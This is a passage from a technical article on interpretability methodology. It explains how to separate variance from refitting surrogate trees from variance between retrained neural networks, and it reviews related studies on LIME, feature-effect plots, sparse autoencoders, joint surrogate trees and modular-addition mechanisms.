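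Ten networks with eight refits each give a variance of (25 + 2)/10 = 2.7 and cost 1,080 units, with one refit costing one unit. Ten networks with one refit each give 4.1 and cost 1,010 units. The extra refits cut the variance by a third for about 7 percent more money. To get the variance that low with one refit per network, the analyst would need 16 networks, which would cost 1,616 units.

Krzywinski and colleagues found a similar saving in a simulated drug experiment on mice. Measuring one cell once in each of 57 mice would cost 6,327 units. Measuring five cells twice each in 24 mice would give the same statistical power for 3,840 units. The same design fits a surrogate experiment, with networks in place of mice, query samples in place of cells, and fitting seeds in place of repeated measurements.

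A small pilot is usually enough, because the analyst doesn't need to know the variances precisely. In the example, using four or 16 refits instead of eight would raise the variance for a given budget by only about 3 percent, whereas using one would raise it by 42 percent. If the pilot's estimate of the network variance is zero or less, the formula breaks down, and the analyst should choose a moderate number of refits instead of an enormous one.

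The calculation changes if all the networks share query samples. In a comparison of two procedures, the effect of each sample cancels, so the remainder of 4 replaces the 16 in the formula and the best r falls from eight to four. For the average of a single procedure, though, sharing increases the variance. With ten networks and eight shared samples, the variance is 25/10 + 12/8 + 4/80, or 4.05, compared with 2.7 for fresh samples, because the average covers only eight distinct samples instead of 80. Adlam and Pennington's formula for averaging the predictions of many networks has the same form.

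Testing whether a training procedure yields varied networks requires estimating the network variance itself, which takes many more networks. As in the nine-tree example, the number of networks limits the precision much more than the number of refits does. With ten networks and eight refits each, an estimate of 25 has a standard error of about 12.7. Unlimited refits would reduce this only to 11.8. Reducing it to about 6 would take around 40 networks. If the networks were measured perfectly, ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate, and 40 would narrow it to between 0.67 and 1.65 times the estimate.

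### Three controls

The simplest control is to refit one saved network several times. It serves the same purpose as injecting mice with salt water in Hurlbert's example, which shows what the injection does without the drug. The analyst can randomly split the refits into two groups, treat the groups as if they came from different networks, and run the planned comparison. If much more than 5 percent of such splits show a difference, the analysis is faulty. Refitting with the same query sample and different fitting seeds also shows how much of the refit variance comes from the fitting software alone.

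Another control is to retrain the network with the same training seed, which exposes nondeterminism in the hardware. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, kept the initial weights and the order of the training batches fixed and still got a different image classifier each run. For the loss on test images, the standard deviation from the hardware alone was more than 80 percent of the overall standard deviation, which corresponds to more than 64 percent of the variance.

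In other settings the hardware matters less. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined networks that learn to play the video game Breakout. The performance of the best network from each run varied least among runs that differed only through the graphics processor and most among runs with different initial weights. The analyst therefore has to check how much the hardware matters in the training setup being studied.

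The analyst should first train two networks with the same seed and compare their saved weights. If the weights are identical, the analyst can attribute differences between networks to the seed. If they differ, the analyst should fit trees to several same-seed networks and compare the spread of those trees with the spread across seeds. Differences within a seed and differences across seeds are both real differences between networks, so both belong in the network variance. But if the two spreads are about equal, fixing the seed barely reduces the spread, and the analyst can't treat an old-procedure network and a new-procedure network as a pair just because they share a seed.

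Software can now remove much of this variation. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) mentions tools for deterministic training on GPUs, and *The Order Is The Message* describes a framework that reproduces experiments bit for bit. But *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) cites work in which fixing the seed and related settings gave identical results on one machine but not on another.

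If all the old-procedure networks train on one machine and all the new-procedure networks on another, the machine could cause any difference between them. Hurlbert gives the example of an experiment on tanks of plankton, some treated with DDT. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the untreated tanks, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. Mixing the two conditions across machines and dates prevents this kind of error.

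The last control is a network trained to use a rule that is known to be different. Without it, the analyst can't interpret a finding of no difference, because the method might be unable to detect one. In the hospital example, the analyst could relabel the training records so that the diagnosis depends only on the tumour's shape in one version and only on the patient's age in another. The two features must disagree on many records, or a network could predict one label from the other feature. The analyst should also check without a tree that each network learned its rule, for instance by changing only the recorded age and counting how often the network's answer changes.

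Replacing the rule completely is an easy test. A more informative version relabels 10, 25 or 50 percent of the records and trains several networks at each level. If the trees reliably reveal the change at 25 percent but not at 10, a negative result in the main experiment rules out only changes about as large as the 25 percent change. Like any test based on fitted trees, this control can't detect changes that leave the network's outputs identical.

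### A protocol

1. Write down the claim. State whether it concerns two particular networks, the variety of networks from one procedure, or the effect of changing the procedure. Use refits as the cases for two particular networks and retrained networks as the cases otherwise.

2. Choose one property of the tree, or one distance between trees, as the main measure. Fix the query scheme, the number of queries, the depth of the tree and the statistical test. Save these choices in a dated file before looking at any results. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* does this with machine-readable protocols and digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes.

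3. Run a pilot with a few networks and about eight refits to each. Estimate the refit variance and the network variance, record what training and fitting cost, and calculate the number of refits per network. If the pilot influenced the choice of measure, leave its networks out of the final analysis.

4. Choose the number of networks from the smallest difference that would matter. Aim for at least ten per condition to compare procedures, and about 40 to estimate the network variance with any precision. For two particular networks, spend the budget on query samples instead.

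5. Train the networks with separate, recorded seeds for the initial weights and the data order. Summers and Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), note that an earlier study combined all sources of randomness in one seed, which hides their separate effects. Mix the conditions across machines and dates, and save the weights of every network.

6. To compare networks or procedures, draw several query samples, give each a fitting seed, and use every sample for every network. To estimate the average of a single procedure, draw a fresh sample for each refit.

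7. Run the three controls with the same settings as the main experiment. If the refits to one saved network produce too many false positives, or the trees miss the known different rule, correct the method before analysing the main results.

8. For two particular networks, analyse the differences between them on each shared sample. For the variety of networks from one procedure, estimate the variances with the formula that matches the design. For a change of procedure, average the refits to each network and compare the averages.

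9. Report the number of networks separately from the number of trees. Give the refit variance and the network variance with confidence intervals, the interaction if the design was crossed, and the results of the controls. State the query scheme as part of the conclusion, and repeat the analysis with another scheme before making a claim that doesn't mention it.

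## Studies that varied the network and the explanation separately

Several experiments come close to this protocol but use linear surrogates, feature-effect plots or sparse autoencoders instead of trees. They differ in how well they separate the two sources of variation and in which source was larger.

### LIME with ten training seeds

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a network's answer for a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs them through the network. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A word with a large coefficient counts as important for that answer. LIME chooses the alterations at random, so two runs on the same network generally give different coefficients.

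Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, used LIME to compare text classifiers trained ten times with the same settings but different seeds. For each test text, they listed the most influential 20 percent of words for each network and measured the Jaccard distance between lists, which is the share of all words in two lists that appear in only one of them. The lists varied with the seed on both text datasets. They report that 40 to 60 percent of important items change with the seed, but this figure describes their work as a whole and they don't tie it to LIME.

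They do not report how many altered copies LIME used, whether every network received the same ones, or how much the list changes between LIME runs on the same network. The distances may therefore include LIME's sampling noise, and there is no way to subtract it. The noise could be substantial because the lists are short. In one collection, the texts average 19 words, so the top fifth is about four words. Two four-word lists that share three words have a Jaccard distance of 40 percent, and a near-tie between the fourth- and fifth-ranked words is enough to cause that.

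Two other results make it likely that the networks did differ. Madhyastha and Jain repeated the comparison with gradients and with attention weights, which set how much each word counts in these networks. Neither requires random sampling after training, and both varied with the seed in a similar way. Madhyastha and Jain also found that averaging a network's weights during training brought the LIME lists closer together. Averaging changes only the networks, so some of the original distance probably came from them, unless the averaged networks are also easier for LIME to approximate. How much of the distance came from the networks is unknown.

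### A hundred LIME runs for each source

Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, varied the surrogate fit and the network in turn. They trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights and data orders, then used LIME on one picture of a bird, divided into eight patches. In the first experiment, they averaged the five networks' outputs and ran LIME 100 times, with new altered copies of the picture each time. In the second, they ran LIME another 100 times on one fixed set of copies, taking the output for each copy from one of the five networks, chosen at random.

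The patch with the highest average coefficient was the same in both experiments, as was the patch with the lowest. The order of the other six patches was unclear in the first experiment. Schulz and colleagues plot the two spreads for this one picture but don't calculate their relative size.

The second experiment doesn't measure network variance, because none of its surrogates describes any one network. Suppose LIME uses 200 copies, 100 with a certain patch visible and 100 with it hidden, and no other patch matters. All five networks give "bird" a probability of 0.2 when the patch is hidden, but when it is visible they give 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If we fit LIME to each network separately, the patch's coefficients are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14. In a mixed fit, a randomly chosen network scores each copy, so the coefficient is the average of 100 random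 draws from those five values. It has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.014. Mixing cuts the variance by a factor of 100, and more copies would cut it further, even though the networks are the same.

Mixing can also create variation when the networks agree on the patch's effect. Suppose the five networks give 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 when the patch is hidden, and each gives 0.3 more when it is visible. The coefficient is 0.3 for every network. But in a mixed fit, the visible and hidden copies use different random selections of networks, and the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.02. This is larger than in the first case, where the networks disagreed about the effect.

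In the first experiment, the spread over the 100 runs probably understates the refit variance for a single network, which is a milder problem. For any given set of copies, a linear fit to the average of five networks equals the average of five separate fits, and averaging usually reduces variance. Schulz and colleagues could have separated the two sources by fitting LIME to each of their five networks with each of several sets of copies, the crossed design described earlier.

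The study also varied the number of copies for each surrogate. With more copies, the surrogates agreed better on the ranking of the patches, whereas fitting more surrogates only gave a more precise estimate of the agreement. The paper proposes reporting this agreement as a measure of how certain an explanation is, and recommends drawing at random from several networks. But the draws average out as the number of copies grows, so the surrogates could agree closely even if the five networks relied on different patches.

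### Feature-effect plots with both variances measured

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured both components for two kinds of plot that show how a model's prediction depends on one feature. To make a partial dependence plot, an analyst sets the feature to a given value in every row of a data set, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. For an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, the analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals and uses only the rows inside each interval to average how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from one end to the other. The analyst then adds up these average changes along the range. Both curves depend on the model and on the rows the analyst uses.

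Heiß and colleagues separated the two sources of variance by applying the law of total variance at each point of a curve. They trained 30 models, each on new simulated data, and recalculated each model's curves on 30 further data sets. The models were XGBoost ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. One version had tuned settings, and the other had settings chosen to make it overfit.

The table shows the models' share of the total variance, calculated from the variances that Heiß and colleagues report for a feature that interacts with another. The models in the right-hand column were slightly different because they were trained on only 1,000 rows, with the other 250 set aside for the curves.

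| Plot and type of model | Curves from 1,250 training rows | Curves from 250 held-out rows |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, tuned | 96% | 86% |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 97% | 87% |
| ALE, tuned | 68% | 21% |
| ALE, overfitted | 42% | 33% |

With the same tuned models and 250 rows, differences between models account for 86 percent of the variance in one plot and 21 percent in the other. The main reason is the number of rows behind each estimate. Every point on a partial dependence curve averages over all n rows, so the variance due to the choice of rows is

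(1/n) × E[Var(f(x, Z))]

where f is the model, x is the value of the feature, and Z stands for the other features of a random row. The variance is across rows and the expectation is across models. Using 250 rows instead of 1,250 should make this five times as large, and for the overfitted models it rose from 0.0029 to 0.0146. In an ALE plot with K intervals, each local change comes from only about n/K rows. Heiß and colleagues evaluated their curves at 100 points, which leaves two or three of the 250 rows for each interval.

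The variance from the choice of rows also depends on interactions between features. If a model treated a feature independently of the others, a given change in that feature would change the prediction by the same amount in every row, so the choice of rows would add no variance to an ALE curve, or to a partial dependence curve shifted to average zero.

The models' share includes the effect of new training data, so a new training seed alone would probably account for less. The ALE estimates are also unsteady. In some cases, the estimated variance due to the choice of rows exceeded the total, and Heiß and colleagues left the model variance blank. They think this happened because the assignment of rows to intervals was unstable.

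### Explaining one model or explaining the learner

Variance across models matters only if a claim goes beyond a single model. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, describe a distinction that Molnar and colleagues drew for partial dependence plots and one measure of feature importance. An explanation of a single model is uncertain only because the analyst estimates it from finite data. An explanation of the *learner* is an average over all the models that training could produce, so its uncertainty also includes differences between models. In the notation for trees, μᵢ is the explanation of one network, and the average of μᵢ over networks is the explanation of the learner.

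Molnar and colleagues showed that explaining one model many times gives a confidence interval that is too narrow for conclusions about the process that generated the data. Their remedy is to train k models, explain each one, and estimate the variance of the average explanation as

(1/k + c) × s²

where s² is the sample variance of the k explanations. If every model has fresh training data, c is zero. If the training sets are overlapping samples from one data set, the explanations aren't independent. In that case, c is the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases, a correction proposed by Nadeau and Bengio. With 15 models and 80 percent of the data used for training, the correction makes the variance 4.75 times as large and the confidence interval more than twice as wide. Golchian and Wright note that the correction rests on strong assumptions but improves the estimate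 in practice.

Retraining with new seeds on one fixed data set falls between these cases. The networks are independent samples of what the training procedure can produce from that data set, so c can be zero if the claim is only about that data set. But the spread among them doesn't show how much the explanation would change with other data.

Golchian and Wright's experiments studied missing data. If an analyst fills in the missing values once and then trains many models, all the models are trained on the same guesses, and the confidence intervals are too narrow. Filling in the values several times with different guesses mostly corrected this in their simulations. Using a single query sample for every network can likewise make the confidence interval for the average explanation too narrow.

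None of these variances includes the effect of changing the explanation method. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared five methods on models of students in online courses and found that the methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. If an analyst explained the old network with LIME and the new one with SHAP, any difference between the explanations could come entirely from the methods.

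Swamy suggests, as one alternative, building the explanation into the network. The first part of the network selects a few features for each input, and the rest predicts from those features alone. Once trained, the network always gives the same explanation for the same input, so there is no refit variance. Retraining with a different seed can still change the explanation a great deal, but any such change comes from the network.

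### Sparse autoencoders nested within networks

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used a nested design to study physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to solve an equation, such as the heat equation, by penalising outputs that violate it. For each of six equations, they trained three networks from different seeds. They then fitted three sparse autoencoders from different seeds to each network, which gave 54 autoencoders with 512 features each.

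The features varied greatly between refits to the same network. When Patil and colleagues matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 (0.33 to 0.37, depending on the equation). Only about 1.5 percent of pairs reached 0.7, far fewer than in the experiments on language models. They give no baseline for chance. By a rough calculation, two sets of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the width of the layer they studied, would have an average similarity of about 0.25 when matched the same way, so 0.35 is not far above chance.

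Patil and colleagues argue that a causal property, the localisation of a feature's effect on the output, was nevertheless stable. For each physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, they found the feature whose activity correlated best with it. They subtracted that feature's contribution from the network's activations and recorded how much the output changed at each point in space and time. They measured localisation as the smallest share of points that contains 80 percent of the total change. They report that the standard deviation of this share across network seeds was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, and conclude that the localisation is a property of the network rather than of a particular autoencoder.

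Their published numbers don't confirm this. The table they cite gives standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.33, which seem to combine the spread across seeds with the spread across physical quantities. The spread across seeds alone could be much smaller, but the paper doesn't list it separately. Three networks per equation are also too few to establish stability. If the values follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one as high as 0.31.

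The conclusion also requires comparing the localisation across autoencoders fitted to the same network. Patil and colleagues compared the features this way, but according to the published algorithm, they ran the causal test on only the first of each network's three autoencoders. A small spread in localisation between networks would be indirect evidence that refitting changes it little, because with one autoencoder per network, the spread normally includes both refit variance and variance between networks. But if the first autoencoder always started from the same seed, the spread would leave out some of the refit variance. Running the causal test on the other 36 autoencoders would measure that variance directly.

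It is also unclear whether the localisation is specific to the features they chose. As a control, they removed ten other features with similar average activity. Under their definition, a negative difference means that the chosen feature has a more local effect than the controls. Yet they report positive differences for four of the equations and count them as successes. If the definition is right, the controls had more local effects on average for those four equations, and even perfectly stable localisation would be weak evidence about how the networks represent physical quantities.

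### Scores for automatically written descriptions

Researchers often use language models to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder. One model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, and another tests how well the description predicts when the feature is active. This score has its own noise, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They kept the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B fixed and varied the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. They also compared three autoencoder designs.

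For all four types of score they tested, these choices in the scoring procedure together produced more variance than the autoencoder's design. Simulation scores measure how well a feature's predicted activity on each word correlates with its real activity. On Pythia-160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variance in these scores, and the design for less than 7 percent. Detection scores test whether the description can identify passages that activate the feature. The design's share was largest for detection scores on Apertus-8B, at 11 percent, compared with 50 percent for the collection of text.

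They also calculated intraclass correlations, with features in place of networks and repeated draws of passages in place of refits. The correlation for detection scores on Pythia-160M was 0.18. Averaging each feature's score over about 14 draws would raise it to 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. For simulation scores, the correlations were −0.02 on Pythia-160M and −0.05 on Apertus-8B, so scores from one draw were essentially no help in predicting which features would score well on another. The confidence interval for Apertus-8B lies just below zero, which could happen if the draws divided up a limited pool of passages.

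The problem was hard to see in the average scores. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance.

The size of each variance component depends on the alternatives van der Ben and colleagues chose to compare. Their text collections included computer code as well as prose, which probably enlarged the text component, and a more unusual autoencoder design might have enlarged the design component. They call the estimates approximate because the experiment was only partly crossed. They also didn't retrain either language model, so the results show how noisy the scores are but not how much they would change with a new network.

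### Why the larger source differs between methods

There is no reason to expect one typical ratio of network variance to refit variance. If an explanation is an average over n query inputs, its refit variance falls in proportion to 1/n, while the network variance stays the same. The networks' share of the total is then

σₐ² / (σₐ² + s²/n)

where s² is the variance contributed by a single query. The analyst chooses n, and that choice partly determines which source is larger. For the tuned models in the partial dependence example, the model variance was 0.0241, and the choice of 250 rows added 0.0039. With only 25 rows it would add about 0.039, and the models' share would fall from 86 to 38 percent.

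LIME's coefficients behave much the same way, because a linear fit normally has a single best solution for a given set of altered copies. With enough copies, differences between networks will account for nearly all the variance in the coefficients. The ranking of words or patches can take more copies to stabilize, because some coefficients are nearly tied.

For sparse autoencoders, the number of queries matters less, because more data doesn't determine which of several near-equivalent sets of features the autoencoder learns. Refit variance can therefore be large for individual features even if it is small for a property of the whole set.

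Trees combine these behaviours. The first split uses the whole query sample, so with many queries, differences between networks should cause most of the variation in its threshold, unless two candidate splits are nearly tied. Deeper splits use only the queries that reach them, much as an ALE plot uses only the rows in each interval. After five levels of even splits, each branch has about 3 percent of the original queries, unless the algorithm draws new ones. Refit variance could therefore dominate the lower levels of a tree even when its first split mostly reflects the network.

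None of these experiments involved fitting several trees to each of several retrained neural networks. Bastani and colleagues fitted one tree to each of ten networks, and the appendices to *Approximation trees* describe many trees fitted to a single network. Each study covers half of the nested design, but they used different data and query schemes, so we can't combine their results into an intraclass correlation for trees.

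## When a changed surrogate is evidence of a changed mechanism

Suppose the hospital follows the protocol and finds that trees fitted to its old and new networks differ much more than refits do. It will be tempting to conclude that the new network diagnoses tumours in a different way. That conclusion rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The surrogates differ by more than refits to a single network do.
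- The networks compute different functions, so they give different outputs for some inputs, and often enough to matter.
- The networks use different mechanisms, so they get from inputs to outputs by different internal computations.

Repeated refits can establish that the surrogates differ. The analyst has to compare the networks' outputs directly to find out how far their functions differ, and usually has to look inside the networks to find out whether their mechanisms differ.

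Two networks that give different outputs for the same input can't be carrying out exactly the same computation, because a mechanism determines the function it computes. But the difference may be as small as an age threshold of 50 in one network and 51 in the other, and few people would call that a different mechanism.

### Reliable differences that hardly matter

Suppose the two best candidates for the first split lower the Gini impurity by these amounts, measured over the whole input distribution:

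| | Age | Tumour shape |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.1200 | 0.1195 |
| Network 2 | 0.1196 | 0.1199 |

Age is the better first split for network 1 and shape for network 2, both by tiny margins. Suppose half of retrained networks resemble network 1 and half resemble network 2, and that with 100,000 queries the estimated difference in gain between the two splits has a standard error of 0.001. Trees would then split first on age about 69 percent of the time when fitted to networks like network 1, and about 38 percent when fitted to networks like network 2. The intraclass correlation for "splits first on age" would be about 0.10, so about 90 percent of the variation would come from refitting.

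With 10 million queries to the same networks, the standard error falls to 0.0001. The two kinds of network then get different first splits almost every time, and the intraclass correlation rises above 0.99. *Approximation trees* notes that a large enough sample can always determine the better of two splits if they differ at all, even if nobody cares about the difference.

The two networks could agree on 99.96 percent of patients and still get different first splits from every large sample. Suppose each feature divides the patients into two equal halves. The gain from a split is then half the square of the difference in malignancy rates between the halves. For network 1, that difference is 0.4899 for age and 0.4889 for shape. Now change network 1's answer from malignant to benign for 4 in every 10,000 patients, all of them older with regular tumours. The difference for age shrinks to 0.4891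 and the difference for shape grows to 0.4897, which gives exactly the gains of network 2.

Removing refit variance is worthwhile, but it also makes trivial differences between networks easier to see. A high intraclass correlation means that a difference between trees is reproducible, but the difference may still be small.

### Disagreement and cross-fidelity

The analyst has both networks, so they can measure how much the networks differ directly instead of inferring it from the trees. The *disagreement rate* is the fraction of fresh inputs that the two networks classify differently. The analyst can also measure *cross-fidelity*, which is the fidelity of a tree fitted to one network when scored against the other.

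The two measures are connected. Let T be the tree, f the network it imitates and g the other network. Inputs on which the tree matches both networks, or neither, contribute equally to both fidelities and cancel when we subtract:

P(T = f) − P(T = g) = P(T = f and T ≠ g) − P(T = g and T ≠ f)

If the tree matches f but not g on some input, then f and g must disagree there. The first term on the right therefore can't exceed the disagreement rate, and the second only makes the result smaller. Swapping f and g gives the same limit in the other direction, so

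|P(T = f) − P(T = g)| ≤ P(f ≠ g)

A tree's fidelities to two networks can't differ by more than the rate at which the networks disagree. This bound holds for any tree, and exactly on a finite test set as long as both fidelities and the disagreement rate are measured on the same inputs.

Suppose a tree has 94 percent fidelity to the old network and 93.6 percent to the new one, and the networks agree on 98 percent of patients. Fidelity could have fallen by as much as two points but fell by only 0.4. With two classes, the tree must match exactly one of the networks wherever they disagree, so it matched the old network on 1.2 percent of patients and the new one on 0.8 percent. In a test set of 2,000 patients, those are 24 and 16 patients, and 40 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The tree therefore describes both networks about equally well. If the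 new network's own tree looks quite different, the two trees are both adequate descriptions of similar functions.

Now suppose that fidelity falls from 94 to 86 percent and the networks agree on 90 percent of patients. The other 10 percent split into 9 percent on whom the tree matches the old network and 1 percent on whom it matches the new one. This is good evidence that the functions differ, and that the tree reflects something specific to the old network.

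Cross-fidelity can't replace the disagreement rate, because a tree can have the same fidelity to two networks that disagree. The networks could disagree on 10 percent of patients, for example, while the tree matched each of them on half of those cases. The disagreement rate can't replace cross-fidelity either, because it doesn't measure whether the trees have captured the disagreement. Both also depend on the inputs, since retrained networks can disagree much more often on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. A disagreement rate of 2 percent may be harmless if the patients affected have nothing in common, but not if nearly all of them are women under 40.

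### Joint surrogate trees

The obvious way to find where two networks disagree is to fit a tree to each and look for inputs that the trees classify differently. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of model on 13 tabular data sets and, for each data set, chose the pair of models with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest. They then fitted a separate tree of depth six to each model in these pairs.

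One pair of models trained on the "adult" data disagreed on 20 percent of inputs, and the trees located those disagreements well. When the trees disagreed, the models did too in 96 percent of cases. Another pair trained on the same data disagreed on only 8 percent of inputs. When that pair's trees disagreed, the models did too in only 45 percent of cases, and the trees missed 71 percent of the models' disagreements. A pair trained on the "waveform" data disagreed on 11 percent of inputs, and when its trees disagreed, the models did too in only 17 percent of cases. By a rough calculation from the published averages, those trees disagreed about twice as often as the models did.

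These were mostly models of different types, such as a neural network and a random forest. Retrained networks may well disagree less than these models did. If so, separate trees would probably be an even poorer guide to where the networks differ.

Haldar and colleagues propose a *joint surrogate tree*, which imitates both models at once. Starting from the root, the algorithm chooses the split with the lowest impurity summed over the two models, and both models share that split. It continues until at least one model's answers are all the same or could be sorted perfectly by one more split. There the tree branches into two subtrees, one for each model. The analyst finds the differences by looking for inputs that reach leaves with different classes in the two subtrees.

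This removes the false alarm in the near-tie example. Adding the gains for the two networks gives 0.2396 for age and 0.2394 for shape, so the joint tree would split both networks on age. Shape might have the larger total in another query sample, but the tree would then split both networks on shape, so the analyst wouldn't mistake the change for a difference between them.

The joint trees were also much easier to read, taking about 21 rules on average to describe where the two surrogates differed, compared with 337 for separate trees. The differences they reported were real about as often as with separate trees, but they found 23 percent fewer of the true disagreements because they strongly favour shared splits. This loss can be severe when the models are similar. For the waveform pair, the joint tree found only 2 percent of the disagreements. An analyst who sees no differences in a joint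 tree should therefore check the models' disagreement rate before concluding that they agree.

In a case study from advertising, Haldar and colleagues compared a model before and after an adjustment meant to reduce bias. The original model already predicted too many responses to an advertisement, such as purchases, among people who don't own their homes. The joint tree put this group at its root and showed that, for members outside the ages of 25 to 34, the adjusted model predicted responses where the original had not. This is a useful finding about function, and the analyst can confirm it by counting the two models' predictions for that group, but it doesn't explain how either model arrives at those predictions.

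### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks that give identical answers can compute them differently. The best-known example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 this way. The networks usually represented each number as a point on a circle, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they then used two different algorithms.

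In the one they call the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying their coordinates. In the Pizza, it takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. For inputs a and b, the algorithms give each candidate answer c a score of

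Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza is the same for every c, so it makes the network less confident about some pairs without changing its answer, unless the factor is close to zero.

That happens when the two points are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. The Pizza network compensated for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its representation of the numbers, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while the Clock network still scored 100 percent.

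If two such networks answer every sum correctly, trees fitted to their answers won't distinguish them. A surrogate fitted to the scores could detect the extra factor, which Zhong and colleagues use in one of their own tests. Recording richer outputs therefore helps here, but it wouldn't help with networks whose scores are also identical, like the two transformers with opposite patch maps from the earlier section.

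The two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely differed in architecture as well as training seed. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer weight its inputs differently from case to case, and the other used the same weights in every case. In further experiments, the algorithm a network learned depended mainly on how much attention it had and how wide it was.

Researchers also disagree about whether these are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded both networks and examined groups of first-layer neurons instead of single ones. In each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in a group's activity, and the inputs formed a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock does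 not arise naturally in practice. In a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, however, the inputs formed a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. In a Pizza network, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to numbers four higher or lower. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and combining several groups singles out the sum. The same description fits the Clock network, though the details differ.

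Whether two networks share a mechanism can depend on how finely the analyst describes it. An analyst who claims that a mechanism has changed should state the level of description, such as individual neurons, the geometry of a layer or the steps of an algorithm.

### A proof for linear networks

The general point that function doesn't determine internal computation doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second turns this into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output doesn't change, because

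W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

but the hidden representation can change a great deal. Braun and colleagues derive the full set of solutions and show that the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary. In one example, they arrange the hidden representations of the items in a classification task in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gives the right outputs. They also show the converse, that networks with similar hidden representations can compute different functions.

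Some of this freedom is superficial. If Q only rotates the representation, many people would call the result the same mechanism in different coordinates. Other choices of Q make a more substantial difference because they change which items the network represents as similar.

The proof shows what is possible but doesn't establish what training usually produces. Braun and colleagues find that if a network solves the task with the smallest possible total squared weights, the task data fix the similarities between its hidden representations. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights also have much less freedom in their representations. Training methods that favour such solutions may therefore make retrained networks more alike inside than the general result suggests. Simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. Neither tolerance of input noise nor good performance on new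 data had this effect, so an analyst can't infer a shared mechanism from equally good test scores.

### What interventions add

A stress test uses inputs for which different mechanisms will probably give different answers. If the analyst suspects that one network relies on age and the other on shape, the most informative patients are older people with regular tumours and younger people with irregular ones. Another stress test is to change only the recorded age and see whether the answer changes, as in the control with a known rule. Stress tests can reveal differences that don't show up on ordinary held-out data, as the results across training seeds showed. But they still only compare inputs with outputs, so they can't separate mechanisms that give the same answer to every input.

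*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which several explanations fit the same network equally well. The network receives an input X that is 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Suppose we explain the network by naming the units that matter, and test the explanation by setting the others to zero. The output still always equals X whether we name A, B, or both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

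Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation that names only B does not predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that names only A, leaving only the explanation that names both units.

The same approach can distinguish two networks that give identical outputs for every input. Suppose a second network also copies X to A and B, but its output depends only on A. If we set A to 0 when X is 1, the first network still outputs 1 because of B, while the second outputs 0. Setting B to 0 instead would not distinguish them, because both would still output 1.

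*Dead Salmons* uses this example to explain *identifiability*. An explanatory task consists of a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of how well an explanation answers them. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation does best, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer all of them correctly. When we fit a tree, however, every question has the form "what is the output for this input?", and more questions of that kind will never distinguish two explanations that differ only in what happens inside the network.

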